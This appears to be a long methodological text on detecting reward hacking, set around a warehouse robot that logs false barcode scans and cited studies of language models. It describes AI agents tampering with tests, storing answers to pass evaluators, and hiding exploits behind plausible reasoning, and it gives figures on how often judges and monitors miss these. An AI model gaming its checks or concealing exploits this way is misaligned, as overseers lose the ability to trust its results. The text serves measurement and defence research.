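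If a same-quantity check stays flat, that is evidence against a real gain only if a real gain would have changed the result. For example, if the loading bay has room for only five parcels per run, a count taken there will stay at five even when the robot could bring more.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, which scores replies as a stand-in for human preferences. Two other language models judged how helpful each reply was on a scale of 1 to 10. Abahana compared replies to the same prompt at successive points in training and counted a comparison as reward hacking when the reward rose but the main judge's score fell. In the most aggressive training setting, this happened in 37 of 256 comparisons (14.45%).

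The opposite mismatch, in which the reward fell and the judge's score rose, occurred in 30 comparisons. In another 126, only one score changed, presumably because a judge that gives whole numbers often gives the same one twice. The classification counted any change larger than a hundred-millionth of a point, so much of the 14.45% may be noise. A minimum change set in advance would have helped to separate noise from real changes.

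The label is also uncertain because the prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset whose human preferences cover both harmlessness and helpfulness. If the reward model learned both, a more cautious but less useful reply could earn more reward. The helpfulness judge would then be an other-quantity check, and the result would be a trade-off.

The scores from Abahana's two judges moved in opposite directions in 9.38% of comparisons in that setting, which the paper calls evaluator gaming. But the model didn't train on either judge's scores, so the disagreement may only mean that the judges are unreliable. If two checks of the same quantity disagree, the company has to find out which is right before it uses the table, perhaps by counting a few shifts by hand.

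### Splitting the gain

In the warehouse, the same-quantity check has the same units as the proxy, so the company can divide the gain exactly. Since logged scans (L) are the sum of deliveries (D) and false scans (F),

change in L = change in D + change in F

| Policy | Gain in logged scans | Gain in real deliveries | Gain in false scans | Unique parcels scanned | Gain in unique parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
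| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 6 | 3 | −2 |

The last two columns show what happens if the company uses the scanner's log to count each parcel only once. A stays at 9, B drops from 9 to 6, and C drops from 9 to 3, below the base policy's 5. For this, the company only needs a log that records which parcel each scan belonged to.

The number of unique parcels scanned equals the number delivered here because every false scan is a repeat. If a robot scanned nine different parcels on the shelf and delivered three, the unique count would be nine and the loading-bay count would be three. Correcting the proxy removes known faults, but a separate measure, such as the loading-bay count, can reveal others.

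The split should use changes from the base policy, because some proxies are wrong by the same amount everywhere. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If the reader logged two stray scans at the start of every run, F would be 2 under every policy, so training wouldn't change it and the gain in L would be entirely real.

The company should also calculate F separately for each run and then average it. Scans and deliveries both go up on busy days, so their difference usually varies less than either one and takes fewer runs to estimate.

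In most experiments, the proxy and the true objective have no common unit. For example, there is no natural exchange rate between a reward model's score and the number of correct answers. Researchers can estimate a rate from the base policy's runs. Suppose the proxy rises by about 10 points for each extra parcel delivered in those runs. If training then adds 40 points and one parcel, the parcel accounts for about 10 points and the other 30 need another explanation. This estimate is weaker evidence than an exact split because the relation may change outside the base policy's usual range. If the tenth parcel naturally earned more points than the fifth, some of those 30 points would be genuine.

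### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers use a same-quantity check to find out whether higher test scores mean that students have learned more. They compare gains on a test that has consequences for schools with gains on an audit test, which covers the same subject but has no consequences for schools.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, did this for a state test that Texas used to judge its schools. Their audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which samples students across the United States. They put both tests on one scale by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students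 of colour. About a third to two-fifths of the gain therefore also appeared on the audit test.

Students elsewhere also improved over the same years, so even the confirmed part of the gain was not all due to Texas. Among Texas students, only white students gained more than their counterparts nationally, by 0.08. To credit a gain to the proxy, an experimenter needs a similar comparison with a policy that had the same amount of training on something else.

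Klein and colleagues didn't investigate where the unconfirmed gain came from. Possible sources include what the testing specialist Daniel Koretz calls reallocation, coaching and cheating. Reallocation means moving teaching time towards what the test covers. Coaching means practising features peculiar to the test, such as its question formats. Cheating includes giving students the answers.

Cheating and coaching in tricks correspond to policy C, since the score goes up without a matching gain in knowledge. Reallocation can be a trade-off or exploitation, depending on what the school cuts. If it moves time from history to reading, and students actually read better, it has made a trade-off. If it drops the parts of reading that the state never tests, students do learn the tested material, but the score was supposed to represent reading as a whole. An audit test that covers the dropped parts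 would show a smaller gain than the state test, and the difference would count as exploitation.

An audit test measures how much of a gain carries over but doesn't identify the cause, so its scores alone can't settle why the original scores were inflated. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, disputes the common view that coaching is the explanation and argues that researchers have overlooked deliberate cheating by educators.

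The audit test can also be a poor match for the original. Klein and colleagues point out that the two tests may cover different skills, and that students may try less hard when nothing depends on the result. They expect any lack of effort to be about the same each year, so it would lower the scores without distorting the gains. A difference in skills is more serious, because a real improvement might not show up on the audit test.

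### Rescoring under a stricter evaluator

Comparing two measurements shows how much of the gain is real. To learn what the rest depends on, the company has to change something and see whether the score changes. Rescoring saved runs takes the least work. Running the same robot under altered conditions takes more, and retraining it takes the most.

Counting unique parcels is one kind of rescoring. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used another on language models they had trained to write programs. The reward came mainly from a weak evaluator, which ran each program against test cases but didn't stop it from interfering with the testing. A strict evaluator, used only for auditing, ran the solution in isolation and compared its answers with the correct ones. In one experiment, the prompt described three known ways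 of interfering. During training, the pass rate under the weak evaluator rose while the rate under the strict one stayed near zero, so almost none of the gain was real.

A strict evaluator can reject good work. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may reject a program for reasons unrelated to the three mechanisms, and in the warehouse a loading-bay counter might miss parcels that arrive stacked. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) take a sensible precaution in *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which AI agents repair broken online services. They check that each task's evaluator passes a known correct repair and fails an agent that does nothing. They also have other agents try to pass by cheating. The company could run the same checks by having staff deliver twenty parcels by hand, then leaving the bay empty for a shift, then rescanning parcels on purpose. The bay counter should return twenty,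 zero and zero.

Fu and colleagues' evaluator has two gates, and an agent must clear both to pass. The outcome gate tests whether the service works under fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the service to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent left protected data alone and stayed within its permitted scope. The combined result is useful for deciding whether to trust a repair. But a failure could mean that the service is still broken or that the agent fixed it by damaging something else, so researchers need the two results separately to diagnose it.

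A strict evaluator can also share a fault with the weak one. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the weak one, so a program that stored the answers to those inputs could pass both without solving the task. In a version of the experiment where the models learned about the testing system from documents, two of the four models passed the strict evaluator on some tasks, mainly by storing answers in this way.

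Sometimes the tests are wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied coding problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or relied on incorrect data, so neither a pass nor a fail could be trusted. Two language models from different companies each wrote new rules for judging correctness after seeing only the problem statements. They had no genuine disagreement about the rules across 424 disputed runs. Their agreement is reassuring, although two models can make the same mistake.

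Training can make a check less accurate even when the check is kept out of training. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers report preliminary experiments with two detectors of bad behaviour: a language model that monitors the output, and a probe that looks for deception in the trained model's internal activity. Training against one sometimes made the other less accurate. They advise having a theoretical or experimental reason to expect a held-out measure to stay accurate. In the warehouse, the company could recount a few shifts by hand both before and after training.

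A gap between evaluators can also arise without an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 AI models 26 long engineering tasks, with some test cases provided and others hidden. On the 21 tasks where the same scoring rule could apply to both, the finished work scored 18 points higher, out of 100, on the provided cases. But only 1.3% of all trials contained an attempt to exploit the scoring. Most of the gap came from solutions that didn't carry over to new cases. The gap was about 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the provided ones, and 24 points where they were different by design.

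The extra 18 points overstate how well the work would perform in use, so in that sense they aren't real. But a failed rescore doesn't show whether the solution works only on familiar cases or the score came from tampering. The difference matters because the first problem calls for more varied cases and the second for a secure evaluator.

### Changing what should not matter

A perturbation test, sometimes called an evaluator stress test, changes a feature that should have no effect on the intended quantity and measures the proxy again. If the proxy score falls but the intended quantity doesn't, the score depended on that feature.

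Suppose the company moves the barcode reader from the sorting area to the loading-bay door without retraining the robot. The reader's position doesn't affect how many parcels customers get. Each delivered parcel now passes the reader once on its way out, and any repeated passes happen in the sorting area, which no longer has a reader.

| Policy | Scans before the move | Scans after the move | Deliveries before and after |
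|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The score falls by 3 for B and 6 for C, which matches their numbers of false scans. The company should also make a change that ought to lower the score, such as holding back two parcels before they reach the door, and confirm that the score drops by two, because a score that doesn't respond to real deliveries would also look stable when the reader moved.

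The base policy has to go through the same test. If dim lighting makes the reader miss one scan in five, the base policy's score falls from 5 to 4 and A's falls from 9 to 7.2. Both lose a fifth of their score, so the reader is sensitive to light, but A hasn't learned to exploit that. If A lost a larger fraction of its score than the base policy did, that would be evidence of exploitation.

This test goes wrong if the change also affects the intended quantity. The new reader might block the door and slow a robot that isn't exploiting the proxy, so the company has to count deliveries again afterwards. The problem is worse with written answers. To test a reward model for length bias, for instance, someone has to shorten answers without removing anything useful, and people who haven't seen the scores should check that nothing useful was lost.

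Scores can also drop sharply when the work is honest. In one of Cole and colleagues' tasks, agents built fault detectors for bearings using data from some machines, and the detectors were then tested on hidden data from others. A good solution shouldn't depend on which machine the data came from. Every submission scored perfectly on the provided data. On this task and a similar one, in which agents filled gaps in satellite images of new regions, scores were 67 to 70 points lower on the hidden cases. A large drop therefore shows that a score depends on the altered feature, but other evidence is needed to show an exploit.

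A stable score does not prove that the proxy's gain is real, because the test covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. If a robot had found a way to log false scans at any reader, moving the reader would not reveal it. Perturbation is therefore better for confirming a suspected fault than for showing that a proxy has none.

### Repairing the fault and retraining

Rescoring and perturbation can show that C's score depends on repeat scans, but not that the robot learned C because repeat scans were rewarded. To show that, the company has to repair the fault and train again from the same starting point, keeping the learning algorithm, the amount of training and everything else the same. It should also retrain with the original reward, using the same number of random seeds, because A, B and C all score 9 on that reward and a second run might produce a different policy even without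 a repair.

Suppose training on the original reward produces policy C every time. The company then rewards only the first scan of each parcel. If all the false scans are repeats, the new reward equals D. Of the four policies, A scores highest on D, so the retrained robot may well learn A.

| Measurement | C, before the repair | A, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 3 | 9 |
| False scans | 6 | 0 |
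| Floor safety | 5 | 1 |
| G | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The repair removed all the false scans and tripled deliveries, but it also revealed a trade-off that the exploit had hidden. G is the same in both columns, so a company that looked only at G would conclude that the repair had done nothing. The company therefore has to judge the test by false scans and deliveries. If the robot had learned A before the repair and still learned A after it, this would suggest that the fault played no part.

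Retraining can mislead in several ways. A repaired reward may be harder to learn from. If the robot then learns very little, it will make few false scans but also few deliveries, so a fall in false scans should count in favour of the repair only if deliveries hold up. The robot may also find a new exploit, such as scanning parcels on the shelf. Wahi observes that repairing an evaluator changes the problem the next round of training solves. And if the company continues training the old robot instead of starting afresh, habits learned under the faulty reward may last for a while after the repair.

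Small experiments often can't show whether a proxy's gain is real. Abahana tried to make the reward model harder to exploit by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model was uncertain. With the smaller of two penalties, the share of comparisons classed as reward hacking fell from 14.45% to 11.33%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 9.0 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, so the penalty may have had no effect.

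When retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare tasks with and without the fault. Gomez gave eight language models nine problems with faulty checkers and found reward hacking in 23.6% of 360 runs. On nine different problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero. This suggests that the faults prompted the reward hacking, but the two sets of problems may also have differed in other ways that affect it.

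The agents themselves may be able to help the company find faults to repair. In some of Gomez's runs, the model could call a tool to report a problem with the tests. These reports described a real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for problems flagged by monitoring the models' reasoning and code comments. Only 1.3% of the runs with a report also involved reward hacking.

### Deciding which runs count as exploits

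Tests on averages show that something in the proxy is false, but not how often a robot exploits it. To measure that, researchers have to examine individual runs and decide which ones count as exploitation, and published studies use different rules for deciding.

An outcome-based rule uses only scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack if its proxy score is at or above one threshold and its score on a better test suite is at or below another. This rule is easy to apply, but it also counts honest mistakes that happen to pass the weaker tests. Its results also depend on what the better score measures. If the company flags any policy with at least eight scans and at most six deliveries, it flags B and C. If it replaces the delivery limit with a limit of 11 on G, it also flags A, and the rule is no longer a test for false scans.

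Gomez classifies runs by what the model does, using a rule registered before the analysis. A run counts as reward hacking if the model submits a stored answer instead of computing one, or if it alters the test files, even if its solution is correct. A language model inspects the final code and an automatic audit looks for altered files. Either check is enough to flag a run.

Hu and colleagues combine acts with outcomes. They count a submission as a confirmed hack only if all of these hold:

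- a detector finds one of the three known mechanisms in the submission;
- the submission passes the weak evaluator;
- the submission fails the strict evaluator.

Suspicious code, a pass under the weak evaluator, and a failure under the strict evaluator are each inconclusive alone. The suspicious code might never run, or the solution might be correct without it. An honest solution would also pass the weak evaluator, and a failure under the strict evaluator could have an unrelated cause. Together they are strong evidence that the suspicious code produced the pass, but not proof, because the code might never have run and the weak tests might have missed a wrong answer.

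Cole and colleagues count any attempt, successful or not, to raise the score instead of solving the engineering problem, such as changing how the work is evaluated or trying to recover hidden answers. Judging by the commands the agents ran, they found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, and only eight of those 38 earned any score.

The table applies each rule to three robots. The first delivers nine parcels but scans three of them twice. The second keeps rescanning parcels instead of delivering them, and the reader rejects the repeat scans. The third scans nine parcels once each, then loses six through a gap in the conveyor.

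| Rule | Delivers nine and rescans three | Rescans without success | Loses parcels by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, with deliveries as the better score | No | No | Yes |
| Act-based (Gomez) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combined (Hu and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Attempts (Cole and colleagues) | Probably not, since it did the work | Yes | No |

The combined rule is the most useful for deciding whether a proxy's gain is real, because it links a false score to a mechanism. It will usually undercount reward hacking, though. It misses any mechanism that isn't on the list, such as the stored answers in Hu and colleagues' own experiment, and it excludes the robot with three surplus scans because that robot would have passed anyway. An act-based rule suits a company that wants to know whether its robot tends to cheat. The company should choose its rule before it sees the runs, for the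 same reason that it lists its objectives before training.

How a rule combines its tests also affects its error rates. If two detectors err independently, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of honest runs and catches 80% of real exploits, then a rule that flags a run when either detector fires will wrongly flag 9.75% of honest runs. Requiring both to fire lowers that to 0.25%, but catches only 64% of real exploits.

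*EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling different mechanisms into a single rate. In the warehouse example, if repeat scans fell from 10% of runs to 2% while scans of undelivered parcels rose from 0% to 8%, the pooled rate would stay at 10%. The company would not learn that its repair had worked and that the robot had found another exploit.

### How often model judges are wrong

Reading thousands of runs takes people too long, so researchers often ask a language model to judge them. Such judges tend to rely on what the agent wrote about its actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports figures for judges on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded AI agent runs on command-line tasks. It sets the judges' threshold so that they wrongly flag 5% of honest runs.

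| What the judges could see | Share of exploits detected |
|---|---|
| Actions, reasoning and the instruction to cheat | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, reworded to remove mentions of cheating | 62% |
| Actions only | 44% |

Because the actions were the same in all three conditions, the comparison is a perturbation test of the judges, and it shows that much of their success came from the wording. The figures may also be optimistic, because researchers had told these agents to cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* screened the reworded runs and flagged 34% of them for still mentioning that instruction.

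An agent's stated reasoning may leave out the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls exploitation implicit when the model writes plausible reasoning that conceals what it did. Hu and colleagues found this in models that had not been trained to conceal anything. In the experiment with documents, about 30% of the confirmed hacks by the two Qwen models came with reasoning that hid the mechanism or presented it as legitimate, as did nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models.

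Even a good judge's flags are mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose a judge with 62% detection and a 5% false alarm rate had examined Cole and colleagues' 2,912 trials, and that the 38 exploit attempts were the only ones. It would have caught about 24 of them and flagged about 144 honest trials, so only one flag in seven would have been correct. Cole and colleagues used language models to read every trial, but checked each finding by hand before counting it. These checks remove false alarms but don't recover attempts the models missed.

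If the error rates are known, researchers can correct an overall rate without checking every flag:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the judge flags 5.77% of trials, and the formula recovers the true exploit rate of about 1.3%. When exploits are rare, the correction is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4%, the same flags would imply a true exploit rate of about 3%.

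Training can change a judge's error rates too. Suppose two robot controllers each exploit the proxy in 20% of runs, but the first explains its actions and the second doesn't. With the detection rates above, a judge would flag 16.4% of the first controller's runs and 12.8% of the second's. If training had turned the first into the second, the drop would look like an improvement, even though the controller exploited the proxy just as often. To avoid this, the company should hand-check a random sample of runs from each policy, including runs the judge didn't flag, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each policy.

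## Reading training curves and correlations, and ruling out other causes

Many experiments have no separate count of the intended quantity. Researchers then tend to rely on other signs of reward hacking, such as a held-out score that rises and then falls, a correlation that breaks down, a large distance from the base policy, or a sudden change in behaviour. Policies A and C can each produce all of these signs, and faults in the experiment can produce some of them.

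### The curve that rises and then falls

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. It calls this a measurement problem.

The standard evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

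They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of a reply y under the optimised and the initial policy, and the average is over replies from the optimised one. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

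best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gold score decline earlier. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

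*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Its held-out score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

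More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth with the plain square root explained 80.3%. (The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

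In these gold-model experiments, a falling gold score shows that the proxy is wrong, because the researchers trained the proxy to predict the gold score. The gold score is therefore the intended quantity, and recording it is a same-quantity check. The same curve is much weaker evidence that the proxy is wrong when the held-out objective includes things the proxy was never meant to measure.

Even here, the proxy may be wrong because it leaves something out. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, but they also compare this case to a proxy that ignores relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. For example, a small proxy that never learned to detect unsafe advice has in effect left out safety. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which could mean that they measured the same features better or picked up features the small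 ones had missed.

### How honest training draws the same curve

A robot that never makes a false scan can produce the same curve. Early in training it drives badly, so better driving improves both deliveries and safety. Once it reaches the frontier, it can deliver more parcels only by being less safe. If the reward counts only scans, training keeps moving the robot along the frontier towards more parcels, past the point where G is highest.

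The table compares such a run with one in which the robot learns to rescan. Each pair gives parcels delivered, then floor safety.

| Stage of training | Logged scans, L | G = D + 1.5S | Honest run | Run with rescanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | (7, 4) | (5.5, 5) |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 | (9, 1) | (3, 5) |

Both runs have the same proxy curve and the same held-out curve. In the run without reward hacking, G falls at the end because delivering two more parcels lowers safety by three points, which the company values as much as 4.5 parcels. In the run with reward hacking, safety stays at 5, and the robot makes false scans in place of real deliveries.

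The peak in the honest run depends on how the company weighs safety against parcels. If a safety point were worth only half a parcel, the four totals would be 3.5, 7.5, 9 and 9.5, with no decline. The run with rescanning would still decline at that weight, from 8 to 5.5.

Utility can rise and then fall without any false measurement, and not only in invented examples. It did so in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, where the proxies measured everything they included without error. Gao and colleagues describe those curves as very similar to their own. Aouad and colleagues also summarise a geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in which optimisation pushes a policy to the edge of what is achievable, where the proxy and the true reward favour different directions. This account doesn't require either reward to contain a false measurement.

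Exploitation can also occur without the true reward rising and then falling. Wahi calculates the effect of optimising two faulty proxies over the same five possible outputs. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare at the start. Under best-of-n selection, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The second proxy overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the start as selection increasingly favours that output. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may keep improving, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

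The curve still helps in deciding when to stop training, since a company that values safety at 1.5 parcels should prefer stage 3 to stage 4 in either run. To learn why G fell, the company can also plot L − D, which stays at zero in the honest run and rises to 1.5 and then 6 in the other.

### Correlations that break down

Pan and colleagues tested whether an exploited proxy stops correlating with the true reward. They compared two saved versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

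The correlation was lower in the trained agents but still generally high. Of the four settings they tested, only the traffic task that replaced commute time with average speed had a negative correlation. Reward hacking, which they define as a fall in true reward, also occurred where the correlation was positive. Pairs of rewards with negative correlations showed the most reward hacking, and pairs with very high correlations showed none.

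Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of a correlation. If the scores are approximately normal, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 between two versions could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

A larger problem is that genuine trade-offs can make the correlation negative. One example is the three comparison policies from the weight sweep, which all log exactly one scan per delivery.

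| Policy (D, S) | Logged scans, L | G |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 9 | 10.5 |
| (7, 4) | 7 | 13 |
| (4, 6) | 4 | 13 |

The average L is 6.67 and the average G is 12.17. Multiplying each policy's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives −5.83. The squared deviations sum to 12.67 for L and 4.17 for G, and dividing −5.83 by the square root of the product of these sums gives a correlation of about −0.80. Policies with more deliveries tend to have a lower G, even though no robot in the table exploits anything.

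Exploitation can coexist with a perfect positive correlation. Suppose policies A and C each work a quiet, a normal and a busy shift.

| Shift | A: parcels, safety | A: scans | A: G | C: parcels, safety | C: scans | C: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8, 2 | 8 | 11 | 2, 5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Normal | 9, 1 | 9 | 10.5 | 3, 5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Busy | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 4, 5 | 12 | 11.5 |

Under A, the honest policy, the correlation between scans and G is −1. Under C it is +1, even though two-thirds of the scans are false, because the robot scans every parcel three times and so logs more scans when it delivers more. Replacing G with the loading-bay count doesn't help, since scans and deliveries correlate perfectly under both policies. The slope does distinguish them, because each extra delivery adds one scan under A and three under C.

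The example also helps explain how a correlation can stay high when the true reward falls. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation across runs of a single policy, but the fall appears in comparisons between policies. C's busy shifts are better than its quiet ones on both scores, yet its average G is below the base policy's. Anyone reporting a correlation should therefore state whether it was calculated across steps, runs or policies.

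Correlations can also fall because training makes an agent more consistent. Suppose safety is constant and the barcode reader makes random miscounts with a variance of 1. If the number of parcels delivered varies between runs with a variance of 4, scans correlate with G at 0.89. If training reduces that variance to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the barcode reader is as accurate as before. Before attributing a lower correlation to the proxy, researchers should check whether the spread of the held-out scores has shrunk.

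### Distance from the base policy

Developers often keep a trained policy close to the base policy because they trust the reward most on familiar behaviour. In language-model training, they usually do this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. However, distance from the base policy is not enough on its own to conclude that a policy is probably hacking.

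*Correlated Proxies* gives a mathematical reason for staying close. It compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If μ_π and μ_base are these frequencies, scaled to sum to 1, the chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = E[ μ_π / μ_base ] − 1

with the average taken over what the trained policy does. Suppose a robot spends 30% of its steps on some action, and look only at how it divides its time between that action and everything else. If the base policy spends 10% of its steps on the action, χ² is 0.44. If the base policy spends only 1%, it is about 8.5. The measure therefore rises steeply when a policy makes a habit of something the base policy rarely does.

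Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Let ΔP and ΔH be the changes in average proxy and true reward per step, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

ΔH ≥ (1/r) [ ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

With r = 0.8, ΔP = 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.35 standard deviations. With a larger distance, χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have risen or fallen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a variant of the bound that subtracts (ΔP)² from χ² inside the square root and multiplies the proxy gain by r instead of dividing by it. For the first set of figures, this variant guarantees a slightly larger improvement of 0.40.

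Both bounds apply only if the trained policy never does anything the base policy never does. The correlation carries no information about the true reward of any new behaviour, which could be arbitrarily bad. In the earlier warehouse example in which every step earned the same safety, the correlation under the base policy was 1, so the bound guarantees that G rises with the scan count, whatever the distance. But G fell under A, B and C, so each must include behaviour that the base policy never showed. This behaviour is dangerous driving for A and rescanning for C. The distance is infinite in both cases, so it can't distinguish A from C.

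How the distance between policies is measured also matters. In the blood-glucose setting in *Correlated Proxies*, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but these small differences accumulated and took the patient into states the base policy avoided, with glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that limiting only the difference between the policies' choices in each state can't, in general, guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

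KL has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Policy changes that affect neither reward can also increase KL. In the online discussion *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one participant explains that the researchers used KL mostly because earlier work had.

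Pan and colleagues tested whether a policy's distance from a trusted policy could reveal that it was problematic. They compared the actions of unknown policies with those of the trusted one and measured how often a problematic policy got a higher distance score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. A detector using average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, achieved 88.9% on one traffic task and 45.2% on the epidemic task. Each of the three detectors they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the detector could find policies with a low true reward, a group that includes both A and C.

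A policy can also exploit the proxy more than another policy while staying closer to the base. Wahi shows this with an example in which the base policy chooses each of three possible outputs a third of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for the second output and 0 for the others, and the true reward is 0 for all three.

| Policies in the class | Probabilities of the three outputs | Largest KL from the base | Largest proxy error |
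|---|---|---|---|
| Base and a distant policy | Distant policy: 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| Base and a nearby policy | Nearby policy: 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The distant policy moves away from the overrated output, so its error is only 0.15, and the base policy has the largest error in its class. The nearby policy moves towards the overrated output. The size of the error depends on whether the policy has moved towards the proxy's mistakes. The true reward is constant, so nothing gets worse, and the example concerns only the size of the error.

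Distance from the base policy does limit how much the error can grow. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2) from its value at the base policy. For the nearby policy, this allows a change of up to 0.08, and the actual change is 0.07. The limit is useful when the divergence is small, but it applies only to the error. A genuine trade-off can lower G even when the count has no error.

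### Sudden shifts in behaviour

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward dropped sharply for four of their nine proxies once the policy network passed a certain size, a shift they call a phase transition. Gradual adjustments to one strategy usually change the scores gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that the larger networks had found a different strategy. When they examined the policies, they generally saw a new kind of behaviour where the drop occurred.

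A new strategy may reflect a trade-off between objectives rather than reward hacking. One of the four proxies merely gave too little weight to lane changes, and another ignored the political backlash to epidemic restrictions. With the second proxy, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Those gains were apparently real, but they came at the expense of political support, which the proxy didn't measure.

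Jumps also occur in the warehouse when the count is perfect. As the weight on deliveries rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best of the comparison policies changes from (7, 4) to (9, 1). Deliveries rise by two parcels and safety falls by three points at once, because the set has no policy between these two. A robot that discovers rescanning may change just as abruptly. But another might start by rescanning one parcel in twenty and do it slightly more often each week, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out exploitation.

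A jump is most useful for choosing which saved policies to compare. The company can run the last one before the jump and the first one after it on the same orders, then compare false scans, deliveries and safety. It should also save policies more often around the jump, since widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden.

### Causes that are neither exploitation nor a trade-off

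So far we have assumed that the scores are accurate and that optimising the proxy caused the decline. Several ordinary faults in an experiment can produce a similar pattern, and the company should check for them before choosing a fix.

**Selecting checkpoints on a noisy score.** Researchers often save many versions of an agent and report the one with the highest proxy score, as Pan and colleagues did for their trained agents. The winner is partly good and partly lucky. For a measured score x̂ that equals a true value X plus independent noise with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value, assuming that both are normally distributed:

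E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(noise))

Suppose the saved robots would average 5 scans over many runs, and the winner scored 9 in a single test run. If the robots' true averages have the same variance as the noise in a single run, we should expect the winner to average 7 in future runs, so only half of its apparent gain is real. If the company had averaged nine runs for each robot, the noise variance would be a ninth as large, and we should expect a robot that won with an average of 9 to average 8.6 in future runs.

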